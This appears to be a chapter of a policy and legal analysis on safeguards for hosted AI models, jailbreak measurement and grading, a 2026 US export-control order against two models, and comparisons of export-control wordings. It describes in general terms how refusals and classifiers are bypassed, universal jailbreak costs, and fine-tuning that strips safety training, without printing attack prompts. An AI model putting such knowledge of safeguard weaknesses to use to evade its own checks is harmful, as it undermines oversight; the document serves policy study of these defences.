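Anthropic protects Fable 5 with several safeguards, on the theory that an attacker has to get past all of them. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers during each conversation, and checks past usage for patterns of misuse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the classifiers for cyberattacks work in two stages. A simple detector, called a probe, screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. If it is, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

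If refusal training missed 5% of dangerous requests and the classifiers also missed 5%, only 0.25% would get past both, provided the misses were unrelated. They are probably related, because a prompt strange enough to confuse one AI system may well confuse another. Even so, getting past one layer does not disable the others, so the classifiers keep running when an attacker talks the model out of its refusals. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic made this point in reply to a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic added that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general information already public.

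### The safety margin

A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. This tradeoff is especially difficult in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls the over-blocked requests a safety margin, and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

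In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers aim to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
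| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, responding to an attack | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Two of the categories cover searching for software flaws, and which one a search falls into depends on what other widely available models can do. Anthropic has built a test of marginal risk into a safeguard this way. As rival models improve, searches that Fable 5 now blocks will move into the category it mostly allows.

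The safety margin also affects what a jailbreak means. A narrow jailbreak gets the model to do one specific thing it would normally refuse, while a universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of forbidden requests. A narrow jailbreak that reaches only into the safety margin bypasses the safeguards but gives the user nothing dangerous. The wider a developer makes its margin, the more often people can truthfully report such a bypass. A regulator therefore has to ask what the user obtained, and should not rely entirely on the developer's answer, because the developer has an interest in saying it was harmless.

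### How much effort a jailbreak takes

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published the most comprehensive findings on hosted models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. A person with a universal jailbreak can therefore use nearly all of a model's capability on forbidden subjects.

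The effort needed to jailbreak some systems had risen sharply. AISI tested two systems released six months apart with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to jailbreak the first, while experts spent more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as much work, and had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expected a novice to take far longer.

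However, biology is among the best-defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and described open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak in a public attack competition, where differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributed resistance mostly to how much work the developer had put into safeguards. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a leading model is well protected, or that good protection in biology extends to cyberattacks.

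The 2026 results do not show a steady rise in the effort needed to jailbreak models, and they can't be combined into a trend because the testers, methods and targets differed. In January, testers had spent over 1,700 hours on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. In February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours that April. AISI also developed, within hours, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that worked in single exchanges, and extended it to longer tasks within days. CNAS does not call the Fable 5 jailbreak universal, and Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for that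 model.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimates how much money an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. The counts below come from its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

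| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | 0 | 0 |

The last two figures are lower limits because the search never succeeded. They also cover only attacks that FAR.AI built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, whereas AISI's experts invent new ones. Together, the results suggest that Fable 5 resists these documented techniques but that a few specialists could get further within days.

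Under a difficulty test like the one in firearms law, Grok 4.5 would count as readily convertible for many purposes, and Fable 5 probably would not. But an attacker who fails with Fable 5 can try Grok, so strong safeguards on one model protect the public only against abilities that models with weaker safeguards lack.

A published jailbreak can spread as freely as an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards, but it works only until the developer blocks it. The time a developer takes to find and fix a jailbreak therefore matters nearly as much as the time an attacker takes to discover it.

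### Fine-tuning services

When a developer sells fine-tuning, customers can weaken the model's refusals themselves. AISI warns that access to such services may introduce weaknesses that are difficult to correct, but gives no measurements. In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples. That model is now very old, but the experiment is still good evidence that refusals alone are not enough to protect a fine-tuned model.

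Classifiers should hold up better, because they are separate systems that the developer can keep running on a customer's fine-tuned model. They might still fail if fine-tuning taught the model to phrase its answers in ways they did not recognise. A law on hosted models would therefore be better if it treated a fine-tuning service as a separate product and required tests of fine-tuned models with every other safeguard running.

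### Grading a jailbreak

If universal jailbreaks exist for nearly every hosted model, a law that treated any jailbreak as proof of danger would cover all of them. Anthropic proposed a way to grade jailbreaks on 30 June, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

1. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
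2. Breadth is how many different attacking tasks the same technique works for.
3. Ease of weaponisation is how much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
4. Discoverability is how easily someone can obtain the technique.

The company later published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on each criterion and adds the scores to get a provisional level, which staff may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

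The scale combines two of the main views on hidden capability, since its first criterion is marginal risk and its third and fourth are tests of difficulty. It also has the problem of a moving baseline, because marginal risk depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have been severe, on the assumption that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak today would score zero, since every scanner detects the flaw. A zero score is reasonable for one flaw, but less so for a dangerous ability that all the leading models have recently gained.

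CNAS had suggested its own four criteria for grading jailbreaks a few days earlier: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, whether it keeps working through long tasks, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The second criterion has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's list, and it matters for cyberattacks, where a single answer is much less useful than an agent that works for hours. CNAS wanted US agencies to reproduce and grade each reported jailbreak themselves, so that the developer would not be the only judge.

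Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, uses the same four criteria and reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5 or 5.1. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested Fable 5.1 for roughly 74 hours with more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and obtained no complete working exploit from the model alone.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

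Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have identical weights, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defending important software. The two releases are an unusually clear example of how a model's capabilities can differ from those available to its users.

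| Test of hacking ability | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Average steps completed, out of 16, towards exploiting flaws in Chrome's engine | 10.75 | 5.56 |
| Open-source targets on which the model gained at least some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

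The Opus 4.8 column also approximates Fable 5's scores. Anthropic found that the classifiers consistently detected the tests and switched to Opus 4.8, so it concluded that Fable gave no extra help with hacking and published no separate scores for it. On the Chrome test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after an average of 27 turns, so Fable had worked on the task before the classifiers intervened, although the early turns may contain little of use to an attacker.

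The gap depends heavily on the task. Mythos 5 was only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing known flaws, but it was ten times as likely to turn a Firefox flaw into a working exploit. So a jailbreak that got Fable to find ordinary flaws would be much less serious than one that got it to write difficult exploits.

AISI judged that Mythos 5 could attack small business networks with weak security once it was inside them. The model completed one simulated attack in six of ten attempts, but failed to complete attacks on a harder network with basic defences or on a simulated industrial system. Anthropic put the model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk, but still added the extra safeguards because it considered the scores high enough to warrant them.

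### The order of 12 June

Within days of the release, Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie (2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). CNAS says that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Politico reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

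On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation on new models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times.

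The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. This also cut off American users, including the companies that had been using Mythos 5 for defence.

The government explained little in public. Bloomberg found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary, although Lutnick cited export laws on foreign military intelligence. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, cites a Reuters report that Lutnick was worried about military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named the risk without giving evidence for it. CNAS quotes the administration as saying that the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions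 on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that officials feared people would use jailbreaks to access Fable's cyberattack abilities, and that Amazon's findings had convinced them this was about to happen.

### What Amazon's researchers obtained

The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested less capable models on the same tasks. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin, allowing routine defensive work, and had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

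If that is right, the jailbreak added no risk and would presumably rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's later scale. Anthropic ran the comparison and had a great deal to gain from the result, but the claim is plausible. Amazon took part in the review, and CyberScoop wrote that by all accounts the reported abilities were not cutting-edge. The claim is also specific enough that a competent outsider with Amazon's report could check it in a few hours.

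The comparison does not fully address the government's fear about what people might get out of Fable next. A harmless bypass may reveal a weakness in a classifier that somebody could use for worse purposes. But Anthropic had already disclosed on 9 June that jailbreaking its safeguards was extremely difficult "though not impossible", and AISI had managed a jailbreak in testing. Officials who considered the mere possibility of a jailbreak unacceptable had grounds to act at the release, without waiting for Amazon.

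### Trusted partners, a new classifier and the end of the controls

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach people who should not have them. Lutnick decided that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain partners. Those partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. According to Bove, the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

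Mythos 5, the less protected version, thus came back first, which makes sense only if restricted access counts as a safeguard. It had few technical barriers against hacking, but the government knew who its users were and could assume that most did not want to attack anyone, whereas Fable 5 had strong barriers but potentially millions of unvetted users.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the method in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks that method in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but too little detail to help an attacker. The company accepted that the classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging than before.

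The 99% figure applies to one reported technique and does not measure Fable's resistance to others. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing office, provided better evidence on the safeguards as a whole. They tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That judgement supports the decision to lift the controls, but it also covers the safeguards in place on 12 June, which makes the original order harder to explain.

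On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He cited the department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Foreign access to either model no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic continued to limit Mythos 5 to approved organisations and to consult the government about adding more.

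Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick had already credited the company with committing to work on standards and releases. These promises may have influenced the decision as much as the classifier did, but the public record does not show how much weight officials gave each.

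By September Anthropic had relaxed some of its restrictions. Fable 5.1 lets every user search for flaws in source code, but not in compiled programs, where such searches are more often preparation for an attack. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained through a bypass in June, which the order treated as an emergency, seems close to this permitted use.

### What counted at each stage

The weights of the two models did not change between 9 June and 1 July, so their latent capability did not change either. If the government had counted only latent capability, it would have restricted both models on the day of their release and kept the restrictions. It did neither, so it must have based the timing of the controls on other factors.

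Latent capability best explains which models the order covered. Amazon had reported a bypass of Fable's safeguards, while Mythos 5 had few cyber safeguards to bypass. But Lutnick put both under the same licence requirement, which makes sense if the danger lay in the weights they shared. The order's timing, however, followed the failure of a safeguard. Officials had allowed the release and acted only when they came to doubt that the safeguards would hold.

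On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of named users. The exemption depended on who they were, not on making the model less capable or harder to misuse. A definition like the ENFORCE Act's, which disregards technical safeguards, would still have covered Mythos 5 when used by a vetted power company, but a licensing official could have approved that use, as Lutnick in effect did.

Of the two models, only Fable 5 got a stronger safeguard before the controls ended. Its new classifier changed what users could reach without changing the weights, so the outcome fits the view that regulation should count the capabilities users can reach. But Lutnick also withdrew the licence requirement for Mythos 5, which had no comparable change to its safeguards. From 30 June, Anthropic could legally have offered Mythos 5 to any foreign customer whom other rules allowed it to serve. The government was relying on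 the company to keep restricting access voluntarily.

Marginal risk is less evident in the government's decisions. Anthropic based its argument on it throughout. Its claim about weaker models implied that officials should either leave Fable alone or restrict many other products too, but they restricted only Anthropic's two models. In his public statements, Lutnick referred to safeguards and diversion but did not say whether the department accepted Anthropic's comparison with weaker models.

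The episode created mixed incentives for a developer in the position of Model A's. Anthropic got its model back by improving a safeguard, which rewards work that regulators should want. But its original safeguards were among the strongest that outsiders had tested, and they did not prevent a worldwide suspension over a minor bypass. In July, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in two rival models for under $300 each. A developer could reasonably conclude that the government was responding to the report it happened to receive, and that weaker safeguards would be commercially safer if nobody powerful complained about them. CNAS's proposed standing process would reduce that problem by requiring officials to reproduce a jailbreak and test it on other models before choosing a response.

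### Whether access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. The government has used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The article also noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk earlier that year.

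The letter cited two legal grounds, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS rule for items that might reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but they found no precedent for using a country-specific rule to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

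A more basic dispute is whether a person who uses a hosted model receives an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the rule on "deemed exports", under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or code. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

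The government could point out in reply that a foreign laboratory with access to a model can copy some of its abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese companies doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing a program a release of its source code, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat with Fable a release of its weights.

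Under another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, each of the model's answers would count as technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. The user does receive the answers. The theory also fits the danger better, since an exploit for a bank's software matters more than how it was produced. But Lutnick's letter put the licence requirement on the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

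The order probably had a stronger legal basis when applied to some of Anthropic's foreign employees. Staff who work directly with the weights have access to the technology itself, and the essay accepts that this access is probably a release. The law on deemed exports therefore supports controls on people who can copy or change a model better than controls on people who can only prompt it. The government exempted those employees on 26 June, before it lifted the controls on ordinary users of Fable, although the legal arguments would suggest the opposite sequence.

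The department appears not to have sought wide review of its reasoning before it acted. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Members of Congress had already asked for an explanation in June. They described the order as a significant new use of export powers that raised questions for the whole American AI industry, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

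### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some emergency economic powers. It asked the court to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement.

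Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Legion's customers could use Fable again, so it had little reason to continue the suit. The court therefore did not decide whether access to a hosted model is an export, or whether the Commerce Department may require a licence for it by private letter.

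## What each export-control wording covers

Under the ENFORCE Act, whether access to a model like Fable 5 counts as an export would have mattered much less. In the text that AGORA holds, the President could have required a licence for exports of a covered system and for "other activities that may support" its development, use, operation or maintenance. A company that lets foreigners use a hosted model is supporting its use, so the government could have required a licence without showing that any technology had left the country.

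The power applied to any "United States person", wherever located, even if the AI system was not American. Moonshot could have published Kimi K3 without US government permission. But if Kimi K3 met the definition, an American engineer who helped a foreign bank install it might have needed a licence.

The bill would also have weakened Legion LegalTech's argument that Fable and its answers were informational materials exempt from emergency economic powers. That exemption does not cover material controlled under certain older export provisions. The bill would have replaced the reference to those provisions with a reference to the section containing its own licensing power.

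Officials could control only what the definition covered, and they could have limited any licence requirement to particular models or countries.

### Deleting the words on modification or safeguards

The bill's phrases on modification and safeguards overlap, so deleting one of them changes less than it might seem.

If Congress had deleted "could foreseeably be modified to exhibit" and kept the words about safeguards, the definition would still cover Model A, the well-guarded hosted model, because officials would disregard its safeguards. It would also cover Model B, the open-weight model protected only by refusals, because refusal training is a technical safeguard too. Model C, whose developer filtered out the dangerous biology, and the weaker Model D would probably be exempt because neither has the ability yet. The words on modification therefore matter mostly for capabilities that could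 be added, since the words on safeguards already cover existing capabilities that could be unlocked.

If Congress had instead deleted the words on safeguards and kept those on modification, only A's position would change. Customers can't alter A's weights, but its developer could switch off the classifiers in minutes, and the bill did not specify who had to be able to make the modification. The developer's lawyers would argue that this reading makes every hosted model modifiable, so Congress must have meant modification by outsiders, but the text does not settle the point.

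With both phrases deleted, the definition would clearly cover only models supplied without working safeguards against the danger in question, such as Mythos 5 for cyberattacks. Model A would be exempt unless a successful jailbreak counted as exhibiting the ability. Model B refuses as supplied, so it would seem exempt too, but the separate test for abilities that officials "can reasonably" expect might still cover it. Copies of new open-weight models with the safeguards removed now appear within about three days of release, so an official could reasonably expect Model B to show its dangerous ability within the first week. A drafter who wanted to judge models only as supplied would have to amend that test too.

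A smaller change would be to replace "foreseeably" with "easily", the word used in the Biden order. This would exempt D, and whether C was covered would depend on how easily a small team could restore the missing biology.

### Weights already published

The bill is best suited to controlling open-weight models before their release. Even if a court held that posting weights online was not an export, the government could have argued that it was an activity supporting their use. B's developer might then have needed a licence to publish the weights.

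After publication, the same power would mostly restrict the wrong people. A foreign laboratory that had downloaded B could run and modify it without permission, but an American consultant who helped the laboratory maintain it could need a licence. So could an American cloud company that hosted B for foreign customers. The requirement might deny hostile users some expert help, but they would still have the model.

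The definition could also cover a model after its publication, once somebody had described a way to retrain it, because the text did not exempt weights that were already public. Americans who worked with foreign users of an old model would have had to keep up with research on modifying it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, with an exception for many recipients based in the United States or 18 close partners. Officials would normally refuse licences for recipients based elsewhere.

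The entry did not mention dangerous abilities or safeguards. BIS used computing power as a proxy for performance, since models trained with more of it tend to perform better. In explaining why it controlled weights, BIS observed that safeguards are easier to remove for someone who has the weights. It concluded that it should restrict who could obtain the most advanced weights, however well the developer had trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

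The rule counted operations in a simple network as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. Each weight takes two operations when the model processes a piece of data and four more when the training program works out how to adjust that weight. A model with 1 trillion weights, all used for each of 20 trillion tokens, would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. Operations used for fine-tuning counted towards the total.

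BIS also accounted for small models trained on the outputs of large ones. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations, mostly on the outputs of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, would therefore have exceeded the threshold.

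The entry excluded all published weights, however capable the model and however easily anyone could modify it. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now", partly because the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones. That comparison has become badly outdated since the release of Kimi K3.

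BIS also meant to exclude closed models less powerful than the best published one, because nobody would bother to steal weights worse than those available free. This exclusion was based on marginal risk, but the entry measured that risk in training operations. It excluded a closed model only if its training had taken fewer operations than someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks.

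That exclusion might not have worked by 2026. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that the research group Epoch AI estimates the largest training runs behind released Chinese models used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If Kimi K3 was the best published model and its methods were public, matching it would take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a closed American model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence even if it was worse than K3.

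### How much further training the rule allowed

Companies often build closed products on open-weight models, so BIS also excluded those products if the additional training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The 25% is not based on the operations used to train the model the company started from.

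Those figures are from the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10²⁵ instead of 2.5 × 10²⁵, and a law firm's summary on Mondaq gives 10²⁵ or 10%. A separate provision, reproduced in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), used a different calculation. It let approved data centres fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25% of that model's own training operations.

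Suppose that matching the best published model takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations. A quarter of that is 10²⁶, which is more than the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵, so the limit on additional training is 10²⁶. A company downloads that model, which took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, adds 8 × 10²⁵ of its own and keeps the new weights secret. The total of 4.8 × 10²⁶ is far above the basic threshold, but this entry does not require a licence to export the weights because the added training is within the limit. If the company had added 1.2 × 10²⁶, it would have needed one. If matching the best published model took only 4 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of that would be 10²⁵, so the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ would apply.

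Under the first set of numbers, a company could add much more training to Model D. If D's original training took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the company could add 3.7 × 10²⁶, over 18 times the original amount. The total would still be below 4 × 10²⁶, so the exclusion for less powerful closed models would apply.

BIS set the fixed limit to protect beneficial fine-tuning, but even this limit would have let through almost any harmful fine-tuning as well. Performing 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $50 million, assuming an H100 chip costs $3 an hour and runs at 40% of its rated speed. That is vastly more than it costs to strip refusals, and more than the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss could spend.

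### The end of the rule

BIS never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule, according to Pillsbury. The department also told officials not to enforce it, but the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress, National Law Review reported.

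ECCN 4E091 was still in the export regulations when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It would have been of little use for restricting them, because BIS had chosen not to control access through apps and programming interfaces.

BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the replacement removed the entry for model weights and the related rule on foreign models trained with American chips. The new controls cover the chips themselves and Chinese companies' remote use of them.

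### China's draft catalogue

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) gives the conditions for large models. The draft restricts a model's core technology, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of these:

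1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

None of these conditions depends on what someone could modify the model to do, and none disregards safeguards as the ENFORCE Act did. Safeguards could even make a model subject to export controls. ChinaTalk reports that the rankings may concern "safety performance", as well as overall performance, specialised abilities, volume of use and training efficiency. On a literal reading, a model ranked ninth for safety could need a licence because of that ranking.

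Other entries depend on training data. The draft would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", both official categories for sensitive information. One exception for important data depends partly on safeguards, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The important data must make up no more than 0.1% of the total and must not materially improve research on core technologies in its field. The developer must also have taken the necessary security measures, and the model must not reproduce the data in its answers. The ENFORCE Act had no such exception, but these safeguards protect secrets in the data and don't involve refusing to help with weapons.

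Some of the draft's entries concern dangerous uses more directly and come closest to the ENFORCE Act's list of dangers. The draft would restrict AI tools for finding software flaws if they meet specified benchmarks. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating and disguising malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

The draft treats open release leniently. Weights already in the public domain are exempt. The commerce ministry promised automatic licences for new releases, which it said would let an export proceed more or less as soon as the developer reports it. In answers to journalists, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry also excluded access through programming interfaces, apps and websites, and "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device. Putting a restricted model on servers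 abroad counts as an export, although a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the ministry has not fully defined the lightweight versions, so it is unclear how far a developer must compress a model before the exclusion applies.

This leniency makes more sense if the controls are partly commercial. ChinaTalk groups the controls on frontier models with those that mainly protect intellectual property, and a developer that publishes its weights has chosen to give that property away. The ministry also cites security and preventing misuse, but an automatic licence would do little for either unless officials sometimes refused it.

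The draft is not yet law. Comments closed on 15 November, and on 20 November Akin still described its scope as unsettled. However, one part has been in force since 16 October and requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies, including licences for use abroad. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release.

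### The four models compared

The last two rows of the table assume that Models A, B and C each have 2.5 trillion parameters and took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that Model D has a tenth as many parameters and took a tenth as many operations. The Chinese row also assumes that the developers are Chinese and used no sensitive data.

| Wording | A: hosted, strong safeguards | B: open-weight, refusals only | C: open-weight, biology filtered out | D: open-weight, weaker, needs costly training |
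|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act as introduced | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| With "easily" in place of "foreseeably" | Covered | Covered | Depends on how easily the biology can be restored | Not covered |
| Without the words on modification | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Without the words on safeguards | Arguable | Covered | Probably covered | Probably covered |
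| Without either | Not covered, unless jailbreaks count | Arguable | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| ECCN 4E091 | Weights covered, online use not | Not covered once published | Not covered once published | Not covered |
| China's draft | Weights covered, online use not | Automatic licence to publish, then not covered | Automatic licence to publish, then not covered | Not covered, unless it ranks in a top ten |

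C's place in the first row depends on reading "modified" to include adding capability. D's depends on reading "foreseeably" without regard to cost.

The rows for ECCN 4E091 and the Chinese draft show the same result for B and C, although only C's developer removed the dangerous material from the training data. This filtering would not have helped a developer under either text. It might have helped under the ENFORCE Act, but only if officials doubted that anyone would put the material back.

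### Breadth

As introduced, the ENFORCE definition was by far the broadest of the three because it set no limit on how much effort the modification could take. ECCN 4E091 was very narrow at first. According to the summary on Mondaq, BIS believed in January 2025 that no existing model met the entry's conditions, but expected the most advanced models to meet them soon.

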